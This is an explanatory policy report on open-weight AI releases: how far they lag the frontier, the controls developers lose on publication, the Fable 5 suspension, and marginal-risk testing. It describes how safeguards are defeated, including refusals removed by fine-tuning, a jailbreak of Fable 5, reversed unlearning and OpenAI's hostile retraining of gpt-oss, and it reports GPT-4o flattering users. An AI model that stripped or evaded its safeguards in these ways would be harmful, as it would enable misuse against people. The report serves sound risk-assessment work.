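# Open-weight release of frontier AI models: what it does to governance, and whether early misuse would bring better regulation

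## What an open-weight release is and how near open models are to the frontier

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. Most of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed: their weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones, and open release had become a contested policy question. Developers that publish weights give up most of their means of stopping misuse, but forbidding publication takes a cheap and private tool away from researchers and businesses. Timing is also disputed, since some people think restriction should wait until limited early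 harms have moved governments to act.

### What a user downloads

A language model produces text by turning the user's words into numbers, multiplying these by its weights in layer after layer, and calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Training is the slow, expensive search for weights that make those predictions good. The finished weights are stored in very large files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Anyone who has a model's weight files, code that specifies how the layers fit together and enough computing power can run the model without contacting its developer.

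The US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this with GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, sending nothing to Z.ai's service. They chose a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16.

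A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can read or refuse them, ban the account, or replace the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, describes how open weights differ in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Users can keep all their data private, they pay only for computing, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model they have built on. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further to change its behaviour, for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's record format, but the same technique can also remove a model's trained refusals. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

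### The options between secret and public

Developers can choose from several levels of access to a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the models in its database by how people can access them, and the labels form a rough scale from closed to open. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, is "unreleased". The public could use Inflection-1, a 2023 chatbot model, on a hosted service but could not connect their own software to it. They can connect software to GPT-5.5 through a paid programming interface. The three most open labels cover models with open weights: those for non-commercial use only, those with some restrictions on use, and those with none.

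Access for vetted users falls between closed and open release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders of important software while keeping the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own account of the scheme and the reasons for it. A developer can instead give the weights to approved researchers, which is much riskier because one careless recipient can leak them. Meta tried this in February 2023 with the first LLaMA model, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. A leak or theft has the same technical result as a deliberate release, because nobody can recall the copies. The legal position differs, since a stolen model comes without a licence.

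Strictly, an "open-source" release includes the training data and training code as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model and try to rebuild it. With an "open-weight" release, they can study and change only the finished model. People in the industry often use the two terms as synonyms. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest "open-source" model for coding, while CAISI calls the same model open-weight. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run the model.

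Open-weight licences also vary in what they permit. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under the permissive Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported by the Japanese outlet @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, so it is unclear how far such terms would hold up in court. They may well deter a company with a legal department, but they will not deter a criminal.

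### Two meanings of "frontier"

In proposals to regulate "frontier" models, the term is usually relative and means a model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. It can also be absolute, meaning any model that can do some particular dangerous thing, regardless of what other models can do.

Kimi K3 shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests that the two institutes ran before Moonshot published the weights. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained the ability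 to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

A law that required official approval before release only for models that match the best closed models in cyber capability would exempt Kimi K3. If the law instead covered any model that has carried out a complete attack on the simulated network, it would apply to Kimi K3, which did so in one of its ten attempts. It would apply even though the network had no human defenders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a path for the attacker. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone directed it to and gave it access.

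An absolute rule also needs a minimum success rate. If that rate were half of all attempts, Kimi K3 would again fall outside the rule, but an attacker who can afford ten attempts may not mind failing nine times. Attempts are cheap. AISI put the cost of a run of the same maximum length with GLM-5.2 at about $46.

A relative rule can also cover a model that a rule based on dangerous skills would not. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by one measure, so a relative rule set at three months would have covered it. A rule aimed at expert hacking would not have, because AI models first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A relative rule loosens as closed models improve, so an open model can gain the same dangerous skill a year after closed models do and fall well outside the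 three-month limit.

### How far behind open models are

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, and it connects the two meanings. When a closed model first does something dangerous, the lag roughly indicates when anyone will be able to download a model that can do the same. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to eight months, largely because they measure different things.

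Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the frontier in general capability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its researchers combine results from many tests into a single index. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This criterion is lenient toward open models, because a model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamplings. When the researchers required an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that even this may be too short, since closed developers do not always release their best models.

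AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber capability. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, matched a model five months older. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek's model did worse. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests. In 2025 it had estimated a cyber lag of six to ten months, so by its estimates the gap had narrowed.

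Estimates of the gap between open models and the frontier depend on who sets the test. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro about level with models two months old. CAISI (2026) ran it on tests fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. A likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights itself, so its eight-month estimate is hard to dismiss, at least for this model.

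Newer estimates do not settle whether the gap is closing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, using an Epoch AI index of cyber capability. The lag is longer than most of AISI's July results, but the tests differ, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend. In September, an Epoch AI test of visual reasoning, in which models work from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, gave a gap of about seven months.

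*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent count. It measures how many days before an open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Between open releases the lag grows by a day every day, so by 3 December it was 93 days behind. Release-day figures therefore show open models at their closest. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on this index, was 175 days behind at release.

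The gap may widen, because the US government has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and closed developers have made distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, mentions a possible lag of nine months, though this is a forecast and Chinese laboratories dispute how much they owe to distillation. Based on measurements so far, a planner would be wise to assume that open models will match a new closed capability in roughly half a year, and sooner if the capability resembles what public tests measure.

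### Who releases the strongest models, and who can run them

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Z.ai makes the GLM series, Moonshot AI the Kimi series and Alibaba the Qwen series; DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi also publish large models. RedMonk named only a few non-Chinese models among the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026, such as Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. Amazon's Ergo joined them in December. The French company Mistral has published weights since 2023. Meta, whose Llama models were once the leading open-weight models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

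OpenAI also publishes weights, but for smaller models. Its gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, a closed model it released two days later, scores 150. A company can release open weights and still keep its best models closed. Openness is not a settled policy for the Chinese companies either. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba offers some Qwen models only as a paid service.

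Large open models are easy to download but hard to run, mainly because of the memory they need. At 8 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the weights takes eight of them, a full server, with a little memory left for computation. Kimi K3 at the same precision would need twenty. A top-end gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each fragment of text (Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion), which reduces the calculation, but all the weights must still be accessible. @IT reports RedMonk's view that running Kimi K3 on one's own machine is not realistic.

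Few individuals own such a server, but anyone with a credit card can rent one or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hosting company, however, may be able to see what its customers are doing or cut them off. Someone who wants to avoid that can wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

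## What cannot be undone once weights are published

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that developers lose control of a frontier model the moment they publish its weights. The developer of a closed model has five kinds of control: it can refuse a user, monitor what users do, correct a fault, keep safeguards in place and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends some of these powers and weakens others.

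### Five powers over a model

The table compares a closed model with a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own machines.

| Power | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a user | The developer can close an account or block a region | Anyone who has the files can run them | Total |
| Watching use | The developer can record and review requests | Requests never reach the developer | Total |
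| Correcting a fault | One update reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, which users may ignore | Partial |
| Keeping safeguards in place | Filters run on the developer's servers, and refusals stay in the weights | Users can leave out filters and remove refusals, but find it harder to restore knowledge the model never had | Partial |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off for everyone | The developer can delete its own download page, but existing copies still work | Total |

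A developer can still learn a little about how people use an open model by counting downloads and looking at the altered versions that people post publicly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. But nobody can count the versions that stay private or see what anyone asks them. A government that wants proof of misuse before it acts will therefore get less evidence from open models than from closed ones.

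In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which by Casper and colleagues' count had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could still publish a corrected version, and most users, such as hospitals, would install it because they want a model that works properly, but a fraudster who benefits from the fault would keep the old one.

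Some safeguards survive publication better than others. A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers. A developer can publish one with the weights but cannot make anyone run it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them cheaply. The consequences are clearest with images. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

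Safeguards on closed models also fail. According to figures developers reported up to July 2025, attackers given ten attempts to slip hostile instructions into a model's input succeeded about half the time. But the developer of a closed model can notice an attack, ban the attacker and repair the filter.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had a closed model withdrawn three days after its release. Anthropic had launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

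On the evening of 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company shut down access worldwide. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a closed developer can refuse particular users only if it can identify them.

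The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

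Anthropic later tested other models on the same task and reported that many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view counts for more than the company's because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. However, only Anthropic's account of that view is public, and the severity of the flaw remains unsettled.

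The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reported, from Lutnick's letter, that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models as well.

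If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived. Anthropic could then have deleted its download page and closed its own service, but the copies would have kept working, and users could have run them without the new filter. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, publishing Fable 5 would have come close to publishing Mythos 5. The government would also have had less to bargain with, since Anthropic could have promised better behaviour only from its next model.

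The order might not have had a legal basis either. Lawyers questioned whether sending a prompt to a model on an American server and receiving an answer counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the theory a considerable stretch, since the user never sees the weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights themselves most cleanly. But once a developer posts them for anyone to download, they probably fall outside it. The relevant regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified software as published, and so exempt from these controls, when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including from a public website. A licence that limits redistribution might keep a model under the controls, though nobody seems to have tested that in court.

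The government could change this rule. The same regulation already controls certain computer files for making firearms even after someone has posted them online, and a similar clause could cover model weights. The clause would let prosecutors bring cases against people who pass the weights on, but it would not delete existing copies. The Commerce Department's control on weights, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

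Something close to this hypothetical had already happened. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series, was one of the models that reproduced the attack in Anthropic's tests. Even if that attack was dangerous enough to justify the order against Fable 5, the government had no equivalent order it could give for Kimi.

Downloaded models also remain available when an order to withdraw them is mistaken. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter saying that the suspension had taken the best models away from defenders for no good reason. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension and cited the suspension as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, The Next Web reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global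 (2026). Someone who thinks the suspension was a mistake could reasonably see it as an advantage that open models cannot be recalled.

### Safeguards that might survive publication

Since users can remove refusals and filters, researchers have looked for ways to release models that lack the dangerous knowledge. The simplest is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on topics related to biological weapons and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To simulate an attack, they then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while safeguards added to finished models had seldom lasted more than a few dozen. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered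 models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering also took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents. O'Brien is an author of both papers, so the later one is not an independent assessment, but it reports failures as well as successes. Another group found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and much less well against narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a finer method than *Deep Ignorance*, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which could save more of the harmless text.

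Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity than to biology. A programmer who can find a flaw to repair it knows most of what an attacker needs, and general coding skill helps with both defense and attack. A developer could leave virology out of a coding assistant and lose few customers, but could hardly leave out coding. Filtering therefore protects least against the dangers that AISI and CAISI have measured most closely in recent open models.

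"Unlearning" adjusts a model's weights to erase its knowledge of a subject. It would be much more convenient than filtering, because developers could apply it to models they have already trained. So far it has mostly hidden knowledge without removing it. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can bring the knowledge back.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent such recovery. The developer simulates hostile retraining while building the model and adjusts the weights so that the retraining works badly. Casper and colleagues argue that this can only make an attack harder, since enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The added difficulty may be useful against amateurs, but a government laboratory has the resources to overcome it.

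Modular training, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic, keeps dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, which adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. Training on ordinary text updates the model's general weights as usual. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only some of the time (on half the batches in the main experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge should then collect in the module. A developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish a copy without the module.

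The researchers measured what remained after deletion by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model had completed when it first predicted text on the subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model has lost nothing, and 0 means it does no better than an untrained model. In a first trial, on children's stories sorted by topic, a small model scored 0.61 on a topic whose module the researchers had deleted and 0.99 on one they had kept. A model that had never seen the deleted topic still scored 0.65, because stories on different topics share most of their language.

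A more realistic trial used a model of 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject, and general performance barely changed. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of relevant text. This was about as hard with GRAM as with filtering, and much harder than with unlearning.

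That was a weak attack. Each deleted module had learned from roughly 40 million tokens, and the attackers had little more than 1% of that material. The heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as much text as they did. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

The results on size are more encouraging. Among models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, having a module made more difference the larger the model was. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The experiments also measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to whether they could help someone carry out an attack. Some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says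 that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

Amodei nevertheless called modular training a promising way to make open models safer, in a post published by Anthropic. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes extending the idea to models that have already finished their main training, which could spare developers the cost of starting again. Many large models consist partly of "experts", groups of weights that the model uses only for some of the text it processes. Under the proposal, the developer adds new experts, trains the hazardous knowledge into them, lets it fade from the original ones, and removes the new experts before release.

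Filtering is the best supported of these methods, and it is reasonable to expect a developer to filter out material on biological weapons before publishing a very capable model. No published test shows that any of the methods would hold against a well-funded attacker in an open model the size of Kimi K3. None of them affects models that people have already downloaded.

### Abilities that appear after release

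A test on release day measures what the testers could get a model to do with the techniques they knew. The same weights may also have latent capability, which people can bring out later with better instructions, better software around the model, or further training.

Very small changes can greatly improve a model's performance. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) raised an existing OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions, with no change to the weights. Anyone who had tested the model only without those words would have badly underestimated its ability to solve the problems.

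Open models can also improve through progress made elsewhere. In January 2025 DeepSeek took models that Alibaba and Meta had already published and trained them on worked reasoning from its own new model, R1, which made them far better at competition mathematics. Alibaba and Meta could not have tested for this before release, because R1 did not yet exist.

Closed models also have latent capability, but when somebody finds a new technique for drawing it out, the developer can test the model again and tighten its safeguards or restrict access. With an open model, the technique works on every copy that anyone has kept. A pre-release test therefore shows only the minimum that the published model can do, and dangerous abilities that testers didn't find may still turn up later.

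This complicates any rule based on a test score. Suppose a regulator had allowed Kimi K3's release because it succeeded at the simulated network attack only one time in ten, and better software for directing the model then raised its success rate to five in ten. The regulator would have approved something much more dangerous than it intended. Testers can reduce the problem by trying to strengthen the model themselves, including with further training, and by setting the limit below the level they consider dangerous. They would have to guess how far below, because they cannot measure the effect of techniques that do not exist yet.

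Not every old model is a growing threat. By the time a new technique can improve an old model, newer models will often be better even without it, and defenders may have caught up. Once companies have fixed a software flaw, a model's ability to exploit it is of little use. But instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous for much longer, because protecting people from a disease is harder than updating software. Latent capability is therefore a stronger reason for caution about biology than about hacking.

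### Stolen weights and models too large to run

The division between closed and open models is less clear when someone steals a closed model. A thief with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer has none of the five powers over that copy. Filters that run on the developer's servers don't apply to it either. Anyone who had stolen the weights behind Fable 5 would have had the model behind Mythos 5, with at most some trained refusals limiting its use.

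Theft still differs from publication in how many people get the model. The developer keeps all five powers over its other users, and a thief who wants an advantage has good reason not to share. A spy agency with a secret copy may be very dangerous, but thousands of ordinary criminals do not gain the same tool. They would gain it if the thief posted the files online, which the developer can do nothing to prevent. The developer may also not know about the theft and so wrongly believe it can still withdraw the model. Keeping a model closed therefore works as a safeguard only to the extent that the weights are secure.

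The opposite case is an open model that hardly anyone can run on their own hardware, such as Kimi K3. Most people use it through a hosting company. For these users, publication has moved the five powers from the developer to the host, which may be in another country or may not care.

No such control applies to anyone who can afford the machines, including governments and large criminal groups. The protection also doesn't last, because chips get cheaper and engineers compress large models to fit on fewer of them. A model that is too big for most people to run in 2026 may be one they can run a few years later, without anyone releasing it again.

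## How to measure the risk that one release adds

A regulator deciding on one release needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a new model only helps criminals do what last year's models already let them do, publishing it changes little, even though nobody can take the weights back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing marginal risk. Most of them were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

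### Marginal risk, total risk and the model by itself

Suppose that 1,000 amateurs attempt a certain kind of hacking. 100 of them succeed using search engines and existing models, and 105 would succeed if a new model were also released. The total risk is 105 successful attacks, and the marginal risk of the release is five. Someone who tested only the new model might find that it could guide a beginner through the whole attack. That would be worrying, but the test would not show that 100 of the 105 would have succeeded without the new model.

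Arguments about biological weapons often go wrong over how to measure this added risk. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of open language models that provide accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Two researchers may both do their tests properly and still reach different conclusions. One gets the information from a model and concludes that the model is dangerous. The other finds the same information on the public internet and concludes that the model adds no risk.

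The result also depends on the baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with web search, with older open models, or with the same model offered only through the developer's own service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the last option is safe, because attackers get past the safeguards on closed models too. A fair comparison therefore includes the misuse that is possible despite those safeguards.

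### The six steps

The method has six steps, which come from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, works out how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states what is uncertain or assumed.

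Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk considerable. The risk was serious before open image generators existed. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Websites could remove known images. But with an open generator, a user could fine-tune the model on photographs of a particular woman and pass the tuned model to people with no technical skill. Victims had already come forward in several countries. Because the generators could run on a laptop or even a phone, there was no realistic way to stop their spread, though the authorities could still act against versions made for this purpose.

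They reached the opposite conclusion about software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders used the same tools, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this work. They added that the developer of a closed model might not recognise misuse, because people looking for a flaw to fix it make much the same requests. They rated the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that stronger models would not give attackers the advantage. They made this assessment in early 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since.

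Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models have raised the risk. They also acknowledged that their own method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

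### When the baseline moves

A more basic difficulty is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Among the 1,000 amateurs, the first release raises the number of successes from 100 to 105, or 5%. Suppose each of the next nine releases raises the number by 5% over the one before. After the tenth, it is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would have approved ten small increases that add up to 63% more successful attacks. If the regulator had instead kept the original 100 as the baseline and allowed a rise of up to 20%, it would have rejected the fourth release, which brings the number to about 122.

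Testing makes this worse because small increases are very hard to detect. By the standard statistical formula, testers would need about 58,000 attempts with each model to have a good chance of telling a success rate of 10.5% from one of 10%. They would need only about 450 with each to tell 16.3% from 10%. A series of developers could therefore each honestly report finding no increase in risk, while a comparison across the whole series would show a large one.

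In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of OpenAI's own open model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any single large jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in the second International AI Safety Report. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The wait could be very long if the data only ever show small increases in risk.

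A fixed baseline has problems too. Defences improve, so a 63% rise in what attackers could do against the software of three years ago may mean a smaller rise, or none, against today's. It also seems unfair to the fourth developer in the example, whose model adds no more risk than each of the first three did. Refusing that release would not remove the models already out. A regulator probably has to look at both the risk this release adds, to see what refusing it would prevent, and the total rise since the baseline, to see how much more risk society can tolerate.

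Supporters of open release make the strong counterargument that a release adds no risk if an equally capable model is already available elsewhere. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". It recommends preparing for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, mainly by improving the security of government and company systems.

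This reply is convincing when the other model is already out, but much weaker when the other model is only expected. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would raise the number of successful attacks from 100 to 105. Each can truthfully argue that its own release will make no difference, because the other company's will have the same effect. If both act on that argument, there are five more successful attacks, and neither company appears to have caused them. To prevent those attacks, a rule would have to bind both companies. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether a government can influence the other developer, and it is doubtful that the American government could influence a Chinese company.

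Models with equal test scores may also differ in ways that matter to attackers. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. A second model with the same score but half the size could give many more people the same skill.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model but not build one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, after which it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

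They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and practised on specialist questions, including laboratory instructions into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. It improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. On further tests that SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run, it scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, then one of the leading open models.

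For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed and stayed below o3's. They estimated that it would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not. In simulated networks that required a series of connected steps, every model failed completely without hints.

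OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The comparison with other open models, if anything, overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. The comparison with o3 was more favourable to gpt-oss. It used a version of o3 without refusals, because an attacker might get round the safeguards on the public version. This baseline assumes that the closed model's safeguards have already failed, so almost any weaker open model will look harmless against it.

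The study probably also understated what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple, and that they did not try putting back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model. Still, testing a model after hostile retraining measures its risk much better than counting how often the original refuses, which is what developers of open models had usually done.

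### From test scores to laboratory work

Wallace and colleagues measured a model's answers, but making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with this work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence, and the difference was not significant.

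This trial is better evidence about real uplift than any quiz, and should make people more sceptical of claims that rest on quizzes. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 times (a large benefit).

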